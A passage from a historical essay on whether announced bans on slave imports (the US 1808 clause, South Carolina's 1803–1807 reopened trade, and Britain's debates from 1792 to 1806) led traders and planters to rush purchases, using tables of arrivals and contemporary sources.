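In South Carolina, supporters of the Constitution argued that the ban might never come. David Ramsay told voters that Congress might forbid imports after 1808 but "it does not follow that they will". He reasoned that Northern shipowners would profit from carrying the rice that enslaved people grew, so they would share the planters' interests. Robert Barnwell made the same argument in the state's ratifying convention, concluding that the trade would "continue forever" unless South Carolinians themselves ended it.

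Ramsay also argued, in case his first argument proved wrong, that twenty more years of imports, together with births and the enslaved people northern owners wanted to sell, would supply enough workers for all the land in the state. This resembles the Danish commission's 1791 plan to fill the plantations before closing the trade, except that no government was organising or paying for it.

Rawlins Lowndes, who opposed the Constitution, believed that a ban was coming and complained that northerners were "determined soon to tie up our hands". The Heritage Foundation's *The Migration or Importation Clause* quotes General Pinckney's reply that the delegates had made the best terms they could for this kind of property, and that on the whole he did not think them bad.

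These men were trying to win votes, so their predictions are poor evidence of what they privately expected. They do show that well-informed South Carolinians could disagree in public about whether 1808 would bring a ban. In an 1820 speech to Congress, Charles Pinckney recalled a more settled bargain, a solemn understanding that the southern states would consent to close their ports and that Congress would never touch slavery itself. He was speaking thirty-three years later, during a dispute over slavery in Missouri, and his account is hard to reconcile with Barnwell's promise that the trade could go on forever.

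### Did planters start buying early?

The effect of the clause on imports depends on the alternative. If the Constitution had simply given Congress power over foreign trade, Congress might have banned slave imports in the 1790s, as Sherman expected. Compared with that outcome, the clause allowed more people to be enslaved in the United States but gave planters less reason to hurry. If the Articles of Confederation had stayed in force, Congress would have had no power to ban the trade at any date. Compared with the Articles, but not with the first alternative, the clause created a future risk that could lead planters to buy early.

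In 1788 that risk was too distant to matter much. In the earlier invented example, with an 80 per cent chance of enforcement, a planter who buys ten years ahead gains only about 16 on a price of 300. Buying twenty years ahead gains about 2, or about 18 if births make up for every death among the people held. A buyer who believed Barnwell would have seen no gain. But buying four years ahead gains about 54, so the same clause could have had a strong effect by the end of 1803.

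Some southern politicians saw the years before 1808 as a time to build up their states' supply of slaves. In May 1789 a Virginia congressman proposed taxing slave imports at the maximum of ten dollars a person. James Jackson of Georgia replied that states like Virginia "ought to let their neighbors get supplied" before imposing such a burden. Congress never levied the tax, although members tried again in 1804 and 1806.

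The state legislatures mostly restricted slave imports rather than stocking up. Sources disagree about where the trade was still legal in 1787. Du Bois lists both Carolinas and Georgia, and dates South Carolina's first ban to 1788. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* lists only North Carolina and Georgia. General Pinckney's remark that his state stopped imports "as she now does" suggests that South Carolina had already closed its ports to slave imports when he was threatening to leave the union over the trade.

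| State | Position on imports from abroad, 1788–1803 |
|---|---|
| North Carolina | High duty until 1790; open until a ban in 1794 |
| Georgia | Open until a ban in October 1798 |
| South Carolina | Closed from 1788 or earlier until December 1803 |
| Other states | Closed by 1788 |

Ramsay had counted on twenty years of imports, yet South Carolina kept its ports closed for at least fifteen of them. The legislature renewed the ban every few years, and Du Bois thinks the state alternated between having too many captives for the market and too few. Southern whites had another reason to keep the trade closed after enslaved people in Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791. Their legislatures feared that captives from the West Indies would spread the revolution, and shut out West Indians first and later Africans too.

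Georgia offers a small test of how slave buyers responded to a real deadline. The *Georgia Constitution of 1798* is dated 30 May of that year. According to Seth Kaller's *Georgia Constitution of 1798 Prohibits Both the Importation of Slaves and Emancipation*, it ended imports from Africa or any foreign place after 1 October, which gave buyers four months' notice. Arrivals in those months can be compared with the same months of the two previous years using the dates in the Middle Passage Project's *Resources on the TransAtlantic Slave Trade in Savannah, Georgia*.

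| Year | Ships reaching Savannah, June–September | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 1796 | 6 | 9 |
| 1797 | 5 | 6 |
| 1798 | 6 | 11 |

Hardly any more ships than usual arrived during the four months, as one would expect with such short notice. The crossing alone took four to six months, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Atlantic Slave Trade to Savannah*, so most of the summer's captives were probably already at sea when the convention finished its work. The year's total was higher because two ships came in January and February and three more landed after the ban had taken effect. The count covers only ships, so it would not show fuller loads or higher prices.

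Officials held captives arriving from Africa in a quarantine house on Tybee Island, where a physician inspected them. The island's west end holds the graves of those who died there of disease. In *The Final Victims*, McMillin (2004) argues that conditions on the crossing to North America probably worsened after the Revolution, as voyages took longer and covered greater distances.

Smuggling makes it hard to estimate how many Africans were imported from 1788 to 1803. In February 1804 Samuel Mitchill, a New York congressman, told the House that by one computation smugglers had brought 20,000 Africans into Georgia and South Carolina in the previous twelve months. That figure is very hard to believe, because it would have been a quarter of the roughly 80,000 Africans whom ships of all nations carried across the Atlantic in an average year. Even if all eleven ships that reached Savannah in 1798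 had been as full as Danish slave ships of the 1780s, they would have carried fewer than 4,000 people.

In the same debate, Thomas Lowndes of South Carolina said that his state had received nearly as many Africans in the previous year or two as it would have under a legal trade. South Carolina had just reopened its ports, and he had an interest in showing that the old ban had been useless. Keyser (2020), in *Primary Sources*, puts the number of people imported by Georgia and South Carolina between 1800 and 1808 at about 100,000, but this figure covers both the last years of the bans and the years after South Carolina's repeal.

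The reference entry *Slave Trade, African* describes a dramatic decline in imports in the decades after the Revolution, followed by a revival in 1803. McMillin thinks earlier scholars missed many voyages, so the decline was probably smaller than they believed. But a rush that began in 1788 should have produced a long rise in imports and pressure to keep the ports open. Instead, every state had banned the trade by late 1798. Smugglers clearly still found buyers, but rice and cotton planters had their own reasons to buy, and nothing in the smuggling reports links their purchases to 1808.

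In 1803 the Virginia jurist St. George Tucker wrote in *Blackstone's Commentaries* that Congress would probably never need its power to ban slave imports, since every state had already banned them. He noted that if a state repealed its ban, Congress could step in after 1808. South Carolina repealed its ban that December, and traders then brought in tens of thousands of captives. The clause kept Congress from preventing this rush, though it had not caused one lasting the full twenty years.

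### The Act of 1807

By then a federal ban looked much more likely than it had in 1788. The House had passed the act of 1800 against American involvement in the foreign slave trade by 67 votes to 5. South Carolina's repeal angered members from other states, and in December 1804 North Carolina proposed a constitutional amendment to let Congress ban slave imports. Four other states responded to the proposal, although Article V protected the clause from amendment until 1808. Early in 1806, during another attempt to pass the ten-dollar tax, members of the House tried to add a ban on all imports after 1807. They failed, but their intention was clear to anyone following the debate.

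In his annual message of 2 December 1806, President Jefferson congratulated Congress on approaching the time when it could stop Americans from taking part in "those violations of human rights" against the people of Africa. Congress passed the ban by 113 to 5 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate, and it became law on 2 March 1807.

*An Act to prohibit the importation of Slaves* took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. It set a fine of $20,000 for fitting out a slave ship and prison terms of five to ten years for Americans who brought in captives and sold them. Anyone who knowingly bought or sold an illegally imported person owed $800 for each. The act also let the president send armed ships to patrol the coast.

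The act's penalties for buying and selling applied only to people brought in after 31 December 1807, so a planter could keep, sell or bequeath anyone landed by that day. Because the cut-off date was the same as the effective date, captives landed in the last months of 1807 counted as lawful property permanently. Traders could still ship enslaved people along the coast in vessels of forty tons or more if the captain and the owner or shipper swore that none had entered the country since the ban.

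The act took smuggled captives from the importer but did not automatically free them. It let each state decide what to do with them. A state could sell them into slavery, and the act exempted buyers in those sales from its 800-dollar penalty.

Few merchants can have first learned of the deadline in March 1807, when the formal ten months' notice began. Jefferson had announced his support three months earlier, the House had debated the same date the year before, and South Carolina's traders had been importing legally, with 1808 in view, since the end of 1803. A merchant who started planning only in March would have had trouble completing a voyage before the year ended.

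## South Carolina's reopened trade, 1803 to 1807

In December 1803 South Carolina's legislature made it legal again to import enslaved Africans, four years before Congress could ban the trade. Over those four years, ships brought more captives to Charleston, the state's main port, than in any earlier period of the same length. Some merchants were hurrying to beat the federal deadline. But the state had banned imports for more than sixteen years, so planters were also making up for purchases the ban had prevented.

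### The state's own ban

South Carolina's ban on importing enslaved people began as a measure against debt. Charleston merchants had resumed importing captives in 1783, as the War of Independence ended, and after a few years of speculation the state's economy was close to collapse. *The End of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (Butler, 2018) dates the first ban to 28 March 1787, when the legislature passed an act on the payment of debts. One section banned bringing enslaved people into the state for three years, whether from Africa or from a neighbouring state. It took effect immediately, with no grace period for buyers.

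The trade had already nearly stopped by then. SlaveVoyages' yearly estimates, reproduced in Statista's *Estimated annual number of slaves who embarked on ships in Africa*, show arrivals in all of mainland North America falling from 4,413 in 1785 to 805 in 1786.

In November 1788 the legislature decided that the first law had not relieved debtors enough, and replaced it with a ban lasting until 1793. Cabot, in *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?*, explains that legislators wanted to stop inland planters from making the credit crisis worse by buying more people. The revolt in Saint-Domingue gave them another reason for the ban in 1792, and they kept renewing it until 1803. Historians who date the ban to 1788 or 1792 are probably counting from these later laws.

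Planters' interests in the ban depended on where they lived. Concannon Smith points out in *The Black Vomit in Charleston* that coastal rice planters gained from it, because new arrivals would have lowered the price of the people they already held. Inland planters wanted more enslaved workers because the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, had made cotton profitable even on small farms. The inland population grew from about 111,000 in 1790 to 167,000 in 1800, while the coastal population hardly changed. Inland settlers bought captives secretly through Georgia until that state closed its ports in 1798.

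### The vote to reopen

Before 1801, so few legislators favoured reopening the trade that the assembly did not record individual votes. By 1802 inland politicians thought they could win, and on 17 December 1803 the legislature voted to let imports resume immediately.

Du Bois gives three causes for the repeal: the state could not stop smuggling, a federal ban in 1808 looked more and more certain, and the United States had just bought the Louisiana Territory, which promised a huge new demand for enslaved workers. Cabot attributes the pressure for repeal to planters with new cotton land and Charleston merchants who hoped to supply Louisiana by sea. The legislature had passed a resolution celebrating the Louisiana Purchase less than two weeks before the vote.

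Fear of revolution remained strong, as refugees from Saint-Domingue continued to land in southern ports. The repeal also embarrassed the state's politicians in Washington. Benjamin Huger, a South Carolina congressman, said the state's whole delegation opposed the repeal, although its members defended the state's right to pass it.

The only measure opponents in Congress could use against the trade was the ten-dollar tax, which David Bard of Pennsylvania proposed within weeks of the repeal. Supporters hoped it would slightly discourage the trade and register a moral protest. Critics replied that it singled out one state, and that if it raised much money the government would come to depend on a trade it condemned. Several members hinted that South Carolina might restore its ban if Congress dropped the subject. The House postponed the bill, and South Carolina kept its ports open to the trade.

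Congressmen gave the same assurance when the tax came up again in the session of 1805–1806. This time the House voted 90 to 25 to have a bill drawn up, but the bill disappeared during a quarrel with Britain over trade. Cabot thinks these attempts failed because the repeal, though unpopular in other states, was within South Carolina's constitutional powers. That argument won votes in Virginia and parts of New England.

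The dispute continued within South Carolina too. Kenneth Morgan's *Proscription By Degrees* (2025), the latest full history of the American ban, describes bitter arguments over whether the trade should stay open (chapter "Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807"). The state's legislators were still debating it in 1807. Importers therefore had to fear both a federal ban, which Congress could impose from 1808, and a state ban, which the legislature could restore at any session before then.

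### How many people arrived

When the federal ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the *Charleston Courier* printed the number of Africans imported in each of the previous four years. Charleston City Paper reproduces the list, and the table compares those figures with the SlaveVoyages estimates, which cover all of mainland North America.

| Year | Charleston, newspaper count | Mainland North America, SlaveVoyages estimate |
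|---|---|---|
| 1803 | – | 2,317 |
| 1804 | 5,386 | 9,717 |
| 1805 | 6,790 | 10,917 |
| 1806 | 11,458 | 17,100 |
| 1807 | 15,676 | 28,892 |
| 1808 | – | 931 |
| Total, 1804–1807 | 39,310 | 66,626 |

The two series give different totals for the number of people who arrived, but their timing is nearly the same. Both rise every year, and in both the last two years account for 69 per cent of the four-year total.

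Official records support the low figure. In 1820 Senator Smith of South Carolina read customs returns to the Senate for the same four years, listing 39,075 captives on 202 ships. That is 235 fewer than the newspaper's total, so both probably came from the same customs records. Du Bois thought the true number was very likely much larger, and an estimate made in Congress in 1806 supports this view. Members expected a tax of ten dollars per captive to raise $100,000. If they meant per year, they expected about 10,000 captives annually, which is close to the SlaveVoyages figures for 1804 and 1805 and well above the newspaper's.

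Later historians found voyages that the customs returns had missed, but their totals still vary widely.

| Source | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Customs returns | 39,075 | Charleston, 1804–1807 |
| Butler, from SlaveVoyages | up to 45,000 | Charleston, December 1803 to December 1807 |
| *Slave Trade, African* | over 55,000 | United States, 1803–1807 |
| McMillin, cited by Cabot | 67,000 | South Carolina, 1804–1807 |
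| Concannon Smith | about 75,000 | South Carolina, December 1803 to 1808 |

*The Story of Gadsden's Wharf* (Butler 2018) takes the figure of 45,000 from about 270 voyages in the SlaveVoyages database. Because the database lists only voyages that left some record, 45,000 is best read as a minimum. The mainland estimate of 66,626 also allows for voyages whose records are lost. *Slave Trade, African* reports that Charleston merchants controlled more than 90 per cent of the shipments in these years, and 90 per cent of the mainland estimate is about 60,000. The best current data therefore suggest that 45,000 to 60,000 people landed in Charleston. The higher end is more likely if most of the missing voyages also went there.

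Concannon Smith's figure of 75,000 is larger than the estimate for the entire mainland. It would fit better as the number of people forced aboard ships in Africa. At the slave trade's average death rate of about 12 per cent, roughly 76,000 people would have had to embark for 66,626 to land.

Even the minimum is very large for so short a time. *Nearly 1,000 Cargos* (Butler, 2018) estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 Africans passed through Charleston between 1670 and 1808. More than a fifth of them came in the last four years.

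### Who brought them

Outsiders appear to have run most of the trade, according to Smith's returns. British ships carried 19,949 of the captives, about half. Rhode Island merchants brought 7,958 and Charleston merchants only 2,006. Another 5,717 people came on American ships owned by foreigners. Only 13 of the 202 ships were consigned to merchants born in Charleston.

However, a merchant's birthplace does not reliably show where he did business. Wilkes University, which holds an 1805 letter to the partners of the Charleston slave-trading firm Gibson and Broadfoot, describes William Broadfoot in its catalogue as a slave-ship captain from Scotland who was based in Charleston. The returns could have counted such a merchant as British even if he made all his sales in South Carolina. This may explain why Charleston merchants appear so unimportant in Smith's figures but so dominant in *Slave Trade,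 African*. As a South Carolina senator, Smith also had an obvious interest in placing most of the blame on Britain and Rhode Island.

Charleston's merchants became much more active as the deadline approached. South Carolinians rarely financed or outfitted their own slave ships in the colonial period, according to The New York Review of Books. But McMillin found that Charleston sponsored more than 90 slaving voyages in 1806 and 1807, and that the firm of Gardner and Phillips fitted out at least 15 ships in 1807. In those two years, slave ships registered in Charleston did more business than those of any other port except Liverpool. Some of this growth may have replaced British shipping, because Britain was also ending its trade in 1807.

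### Where the captives went

Senator Smith told the Senate that most of the captives went on to the Territories, the western lands that were not yet states. *Slave Trade, African* suggests that traders re-exported perhaps half. Cabot concludes instead that South Carolina's own cotton planters bought the large majority.

The traffic by sea to New Orleans is the easiest part to measure. Traders shipped about 2,000 people there from Charleston in the four years before the federal ban. These captives made up nearly 30 per cent of the enslaved people brought into the Territory of Orleans, which covered most of present-day Louisiana. They were no more than about 4 per cent of those who had landed in Charleston.

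Congress had tried to prevent this traffic. An act of March 1804 barred slave imports into the territory from abroad, along with any enslaved person brought into the United States since May 1798. Louisiana's planters protested, and some officials feared that the planters might turn against their new government. In March 1805 Congress replaced the act with a looser one, which traders took as permission to bring in enslaved people from other parts of the country. Traders could then take a ship from Africa through customs at Charleston and send its captives on to New Orleans as domestic property. They often moved the captives from one ship to another in the harbour without bringing them ashore. A House committee reported on this practice in 1806, but Congress dropped the bill that would have stopped it.

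A shipping list from March 1807, transcribed in Woodtor's *Inward Slave Manifests for the Port of New Orleans*, records one of these journeys. James Gordon sent a "New negro man with a collar" from Charleston on the brig *Adventine*. Traders used "new negro" to mean someone who had recently arrived from Africa.

Nobody has a comparable count for Georgia or for Natchez, a cotton district on the Mississippi. If half of Charleston's arrivals left the state, at least 20,000 people must have travelled overland or through ports other than New Orleans. That would be a very large movement to have left so little evidence. Butler also writes that almost all the new arrivals had moved westward by the end of 1808, but South Carolina's own cotton districts lay west of Charleston, so many of those who went west may have stayed in the state.

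### What the hurry meant for the captives

Butler knows of no surviving narrative by anyone who made the crossing from Africa to Charleston. Historians have to rely on shipping records, newspapers and the accounts of white observers. The ship *Fair American* took 101 people from the Îles de Los, off present-day Guinea, and landed 88 of them in Charleston on 7 January 1807, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Trafficking Ship “Fair American” Delivers 88 Enslaved Africans Into Charleston, South Carolina*. The other 13 died at sea. If captives bound for the mainland died at the average rate for the whole slave trade, about 9,000 of them died on the way between 1804 and 1807.

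The average load fell from more than 200 people a voyage to roughly 150 in the last 22 months, when about 30,000 people landed on nearly 200 voyages. These averages do not support Butler's belief that captains packed more people into each ship than in any earlier period. But the later ships may have been smaller and just as crowded, and many of the figures are themselves averages that would hide overloading. According to McMillin, so many ships were waiting on the African coast in 1807 that captains could not find enough of the young men who sold for the highest prices. Some sailed half full, and others took old or sick people whom they later struggled to sell. In November the *Courier* reported that the brig *Nancy* was lying at the Îles de Los with 94 captives on board and the entire crew dead.

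Charleston had also relaxed its precautions against disease. In the colonial period, ships from Africa had to stop for at least ten days at Sullivan's Island, where the colony built a quarantine house in 1754. In 1800 the Medical Society of South Carolina advised the state to relax quarantine for yellow fever, and by August 1802 the society considered such quarantine unnecessary. Its president, David Ramsay, had defended the Constitution's slave-trade clause to the state's voters.

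Concannon Smith argues that Ramsay and his colleagues put public health at risk to make the slave trade easier. Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Savannah were tightening their rules at the time. Ramsay was deeply in debt, had put his wife's $25,000 inheritance into a canal serving the cotton country, and had inherited 7,000 acres in Georgia suited to cotton. This gave him a motive, but Concannon Smith admits that there is no direct proof he acted on it. Ramsay's old teacher Benjamin Rush, the country's most famous doctor, had argued since 1793 that yellow fever was neither imported nor contagious, so Ramsay could have given the same advice without any interest in the trade.

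By early 1806 the city's wharves were dangerously congested. On 17 February the city council ordered every ship carrying captives from abroad to use Gadsden's Wharf, on the northern edge of the city. The *Duddon*, carrying 173 people, was the first to do so. Merchants kept many of the later arrivals in warehouses on the wharf, where people died of fever, exposure and frostbite. One observer reported about 700 deaths in three months, and carpenters made coffins every day. More than 12,000 people passed through the port in the last three months of legal trading. If the 700 deaths occurred among them, about one in 17 died before being sold.

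### Captives held back for higher prices

Merchants were holding some of these people back from sale in the warehouses, because the ban did not cover people already landed and prices were expected to rise once no more ships could come. Butler estimates that several thousand of the last arrivals remained unsold until the middle of 1808. Late in 1807 the *Courier* had carried a notice calling a meeting of everyone with an interest in the slave trade. The notice gave no purpose, but McMillin suspects that the merchants were agreeing to limit sales.

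Waiting was deadly for the captives and expensive for the merchants. If one person in 17 died over three months, and the money could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere, prices had to rise by about 9 per cent for a merchant to break even. That excludes the cost of food and shelter, and captives held in a warehouse earned their owners nothing. Merchants who accepted these costs must have been fairly confident that the government would enforce the ban, whereas the Danish planters of the 1790s had bet that theirs would not be enforced.

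### Was it the deadline?

McMillin attributes the boom to people knowing that this was their last chance to import Africans. The evidence for this is strongest in 1807. The 12,000 arrivals in the final three months exceeded the *Courier*'s count for all of 1806, and made up between a third and three-quarters of the 1807 total, depending on which count is right. According to UNC Greensboro's summary of *Petition #11380708*, Charleston's merchants and planters asked the US Senate for relief from the new law. They feared that ships they had sent out would arrive after 1 January 1808, and called their position a "distressful and unfortunate predicament". Merchants whose ships might miss the date by days or weeks were clearly trying to fit in one more voyage.

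The earlier years are harder to explain. Pent-up demand after such a long closure must account for some of the imports of 1804 and 1805, but buyers catching up on postponed purchases should do most of their buying soon after the ports open. That is roughly what happened after the War of Independence, when mainland arrivals reached 4,980 in 1784, stayed high for another year and then collapsed as credit ran out. After 1803, arrivals instead rose every year, by larger amounts as 1808 approached.

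Cotton could have produced a similar rise without any deadline. More planters were moving inland each year, and they needed workers to clear land and pick the crop. Imports had also grown this fast before, when no ban was in prospect. Mainland arrivals grew about two and a half times between 1771 and 1773, from 3,922 to 10,141, and by about the same proportion between 1805 and 1807. But the total for 1807 was nearly three times that of any year before 1804.

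South Carolina's slave imports had also risen before an earlier closure. In August 1764 the colony passed a temporary tax high enough to stop slave imports, but captives continued to arrive legally until November 1765. Mainland arrivals rose from 4,375 in 1763 to 8,876 in 1765, then fell to 2,258 in 1766. The return of peace in 1763 would have helped the trade recover, but the peak came just before the ports closed.

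Smuggling matters mainly because it affects the baseline. If it was as heavy as Thomas Lowndes told Congress, much of the jump in 1804 was only a change in what officials recorded. *Slave Trade, African* estimates much less smuggling, about 7,500 people brought into the country during the 1790s, or 750 a year. That would explain less than a tenth of the arrivals in 1804 and none of the steep rise in 1806 and 1807.

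The Louisiana Purchase seems to explain the vote better than cotton does. Shugerman (2002), in *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade*, argues that the Purchase drove the repeal, and that the state's politicians gave up immediate financial and electoral advantages for the sake of the South as a whole. As Concannon Smith explains the argument, coastal planters accepted a fall in the value of the people they held to establish slavery in the West, where new slaveholding regions would add to southern political power. This would explain why the coast stopped blocking a measure that mainly helped inland planters, which cotton alone does not. Kenneth Morgan also connects the reopening to the Purchase, which gave Charleston the chance to supply enslaved people to both New Orleans and Natchez.

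But inland politicians already thought in 1802 that they could reopen the trade, a year before France offered to sell Louisiana. The trade also brought about 25,000 more people to the mainland in 1806 and 1807 than in the previous two years, far more than the 2,000 shipped to New Orleans. The hope of selling people in Louisiana may have decided the vote, but shipments by sea to New Orleans cannot have caused most of the later rise.

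The prospect of a federal ban also made Louisiana's demand for enslaved workers more urgent. Without a ban, planters could have settled the new land gradually and bought workers from Africa as they needed them. With a ban possible from 1808, anyone who wanted to supply western cotton land with enslaved Africans had about four years to do so. Du Bois's causes therefore worked together, and it may be impossible to measure how much each contributed.

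### Would the trade have reopened without the 1808 date?

If Congress had never had the power to ban slave imports, inland representatives would probably still have won a vote to reopen the trade eventually, because cotton profits would have kept attracting settlers inland and those representatives were gaining strength before the Purchase. But coastal planters would have had more to lose, because an open trade with no end date could have held down the value of their slaves indefinitely. They had much less to fear from a trade that would probably last only four years and be followed by a federal ban that would support prices. Inland planters would also have had less reason to hurry, since they could have tried again at any later session. With the 1808 date, each further year of closure was likely to be a year of imports lost for good. The date therefore probably brought the repeal forward,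 although no known speech or letter proves that it changed the result in December 1803.

How much of the boom counts as an anticipatory surge depends heavily on whether the trade would have reopened anyway. If so, a reasonable baseline is the average of 1804 and 1805, about 10,300 people a year, which is already slightly above the peak year of the colonial period. Mainland arrivals in 1806 and 1807 together exceeded this baseline by about 25,000, or 38 per cent of the four-year total. Some of the 25,000 would have been brought because of cotton, and some because British merchants were facing a ban of their own.

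If the ports would have stayed closed without the 1808 date, the baseline is far lower. SlaveVoyages estimates that only about 4,900 people reached the mainland from Africa between 1800 and 1803, when nearly all the trade was illegal. On that basis, the approaching ban accounts for about 62,000 of the 66,626 arrivals, though the number would be smaller if smugglers brought in many more people than estimated.

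## Britain's debate over delay and its short notice of 1807

The British shipowners who supplied Charleston also faced a ban at home. Members of Parliament had argued since 1792 over how much notice to give them. In 1806 ministers said openly that slave traders would hurry to beat a ban, and they passed a law to prevent such a rush.

### Dundas's case for delay

On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in the House of Commons, moved that the trade ought to end. Henry Dundas, the home secretary and a close ally of the prime minister, William Pitt, said he agreed with the aim but not with an abrupt ban, and proposed adding the word "gradually". The House passed the amended motion by a large majority.

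Dundas argued that people had invested in the trade with Parliament's approval, so Parliament should respect their property. He also doubted that an abrupt ban would work, because ships under neutral flags might keep supplying British planters. He preferred regulations that would raise the number of births on the plantations. Children of newly imported Africans would be born free but would have to work for some years to repay the cost of their upbringing.

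A planter named Baillie told the House that he and others had bought land on St Vincent, where land had sold quickly until people heard of a plan to abolish the slave trade. He said the buyers had since done little with their hundreds of acres, which would be worthless without new workers. Baillie wanted compensation, so he had reason to exaggerate, but his complaint shows how the threat of a ban could also reduce demand for captives. Planters with established fields had reason to buy people early, while those with uncleared land might abandon it because it would need new workers for years.

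Wilberforce argued against delay by describing the trade's violence in an ordinary year. In August 1791 the captains of six British ships at Calabar, in what is now Nigeria, decided that local traders were asking too much for captives. The ships fired on the town for three hours, until the traders gave way. Wilberforce asked those who would allow the trade three or four more years to think of such scenes, and refused any share in "the blood which would be spilled in this horrid interval". He did not predict that a deadline would increase the violence.

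Pitt also wanted to end the trade immediately, and part of his argument was economic. According to Lord Grenville's later summary, Pitt argued that an owner gained nothing by buying a new captive, once the purchase price, the cost of upkeep and the many deaths in the first months were weighed against the value of the labour. If he was right, planters did not need a delay, but they kept buying, so they evidently disagreed. Charles James Fox, who led the opposition, also supported immediate abolition. In an 1806 speech reprinted in African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011), Fox recalled the vote for gradual abolition and said, "I was always for an immediate abolition".

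### The date of 1796

Dundas presented the Commons with a detailed plan to end the trade in 1800 on 23 April 1792. He had already discussed his strategy in private with the committee of planters and merchants organising opposition to the ban, according to Edinburgh University Press (2021). One of the merchants, George Hibbert, saw the talks as a "means of escaping our entire destruction". The bishop of London later claimed that Dundas had agreed on 1800 with the planters' allies in Parliament, and that he withdrew from the proceedings when he could not get the House to accept that date. Fox said in 1796 that the plan had not won over a single West Indian.

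The Commons chose 1 January 1796 instead, but the House of Lords never ratified it. Morgan explains that by the time the Commons took up the question again in 1796, the Terror in France and the war in Saint-Domingue had made abolition look dangerous.

A vote in one House did not make the ban law, but for a year or two traders had to allow for the trade closing in 1796. Landings of enslaved people in the British Caribbean reached a record in 1793, and some planters may have been buying ahead of the possible closure.

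Historians still argue over Dundas's responsibility for the delay. In 2021 Edinburgh's council approved a plaque for his monument that blames him for the enslavement of more than half a million Africans. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer", while Tom Devine described the plaque's rewording as bad history. The plaque's figure makes sense only if an immediate ban could have become law in 1792. The Lords would not accept a ban even with more than three years' notice, so it is hard to believe that they would have accepted an immediate one. The Commons had rejected Wilberforce's proposal in 1791 and might have done so again without Dundas's amendment.

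### What the planters did with the time

In 1797 the Commons asked the king to consult the colonial assemblies about measures that would let the slave trade end gradually. Some islands replied that they might improve the condition of the people they held, but never in order to end the trade, which they called their birthright. General Prevost reported from Dominica that the island's new law protecting slaves had been intended from the start to keep Britain from interfering.

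Morgan's evidence is more favourable to Dundas. Some planters gave women relief from work around childbirth and paid them for raising children, and in parts of the British West Indies births began to exceed deaths. In 1801 an attorney in Barbados said he would as soon advise a client to throw money into the sea as to buy Africans. But Morgan also finds that planters were by then working people harder than ever.

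Better treatment on old estates could not supply enough workers for the unplanted land in Britain's newer colonies. Britain had taken Trinidad from Spain, and it recaptured Demerara, in present-day Guyana, in 1803. In *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade*, Drescher recounts George Canning's 1802 warning to the Commons that Trinidad had almost as much unplanted sugar land as Jamaica, and that Jamaica had imported nearly 700,000 Africans over a century to reach an enslaved population of 250,000. The demand for workers on this new land would have raised British imports even without any fear of a ban.

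Wilberforce thought delay defeated its own purpose. He told the Commons in June 1806 that as long as planters could turn to the slave market, "so long would the system of breeding be neglected". Planters in the Danish islands had done much the same during their grace period.

In the same debate Samuel Romilly, the solicitor general, said that traders had taken 360,000 people from Africa since Parliament resolved to end the trade. He seems to count from the votes of 1792 in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, but from 1796, when the ban should have begun, in another report. The later date fits better because it implies 36,000 people a year, close to the rate in Martin Meredith's estimate, quoted in *Slave Trade Act 1807*, that British ships landed nearly 400,000 people between 1791 and 1800. Wilberforce had put deaths at sea at between 10 and 11 per cent in 1791. At that rate, between 36,000 and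 40,000 of Romilly's 360,000 would have died at sea.

### The rush that ministers expected

Before 1806, a trader could not easily have predicted when Britain would ban the slave trade. The Commons passed a bill in 1804, but the Lords postponed it. The next year the Commons rejected another bill by 77 votes to 70. The prospects for a ban improved in early 1806, when Pitt died and Grenville and Fox, who both opposed the trade, formed a government.

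Abolitionists began with the branches of the trade that were easiest to attack. An order of 1805 had restricted imports into the colonies that Britain had conquered during the war. In May 1806 Parliament passed an act confirming that order. The act also barred British subjects from importing captives into territories "belonging to any Foreign Sovereign, State or Power", according to its title in pdavis.nl's *Acts of Parliament on slavery and the slave trade*. On its face, the ban covered the United States, which may help explain why Charleston's merchants fitted out so many ships of their own in 1806 and 1807.

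On 10 June 1806 Fox moved that the House would abolish the rest of the trade "with all practicable expedition". The resolution gave no date, because Fox thought it too late in the session to get a bill through the Lords. It passed by 114 votes to 15, and the Lords agreed to it two weeks later.

Lord Castlereagh, a former war secretary, saw the danger in announcing a ban without imposing one. According to one report of his speech, he called such resolutions the slave merchants' harvests and warned that "They would go for more slaves than usual in the interim." Hansard's version omits this remark but includes his question about why the House did not abolish the trade immediately if it could. Castlereagh preferred a high, rising duty on new captives, with the proceeds going to planters who encouraged births. Sir John Newport objected that every increase in the duty would make smuggling more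 profitable. A duty that rose on a known schedule would also have given planters a reason to buy before each increase.

Ministers shared Castlereagh's fear of a rush and meant to prevent one. Hansard records that Fox brought in a bill on 13 June, three days after his resolution passed, to keep new ships out of the trade. According to Hansard, Grenville told the Lords on 15 July that without the bill traders would try to pour a "superabundant supply of slaves" into the West Indies before abolition. He added that it would save British subjects from entering a trade in which they were certain to lose money.

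The bill became law on 21 July 1806. According to the text in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*, no ship could leave a port in Great Britain to collect captives after 1 August unless the same owner had used it in the slave trade before that day or someone had contracted for it for that purpose before 10 June. Owners had to prove this on oath, and they owed £50 for every captive carried in breach of the act. The Treasury could also license replacements for ships captured or condemned since the start of the year, if the new vessels were no larger. The act was to last for two years after the end of the session.

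The cut-off date for contracts was the day of Fox's resolution, so nobody could order a ship in response to the news and claim the exemption. The rule for ships already in use was looser. A merchant who bought a vessel after 10 June and got it to sea before 1 August would apparently have qualified, though seven weeks was little time to fit out a slave ship. The act also didn't restrict how many voyages existing ships could make, so it limited the size of the fleet and only indirectly the number of people taken.

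According to Hansard, lawyers for Jamaica and for several merchants told the Lords that the bill was an attempt to abolish the trade "by a side wind", and asked that it last one year instead of two. Lord Eldon complained that if one part-owner of a ship died or went bankrupt, the others could no longer use it. The Earl of Lauderdale replied that traders had received ample notice that Parliament meant to end the trade. He also opposed letting new owners take over the ships, because each would later claim compensation. The Lords rejected every amendment, including one that would have given merchants another month.

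### The two dates of 1807

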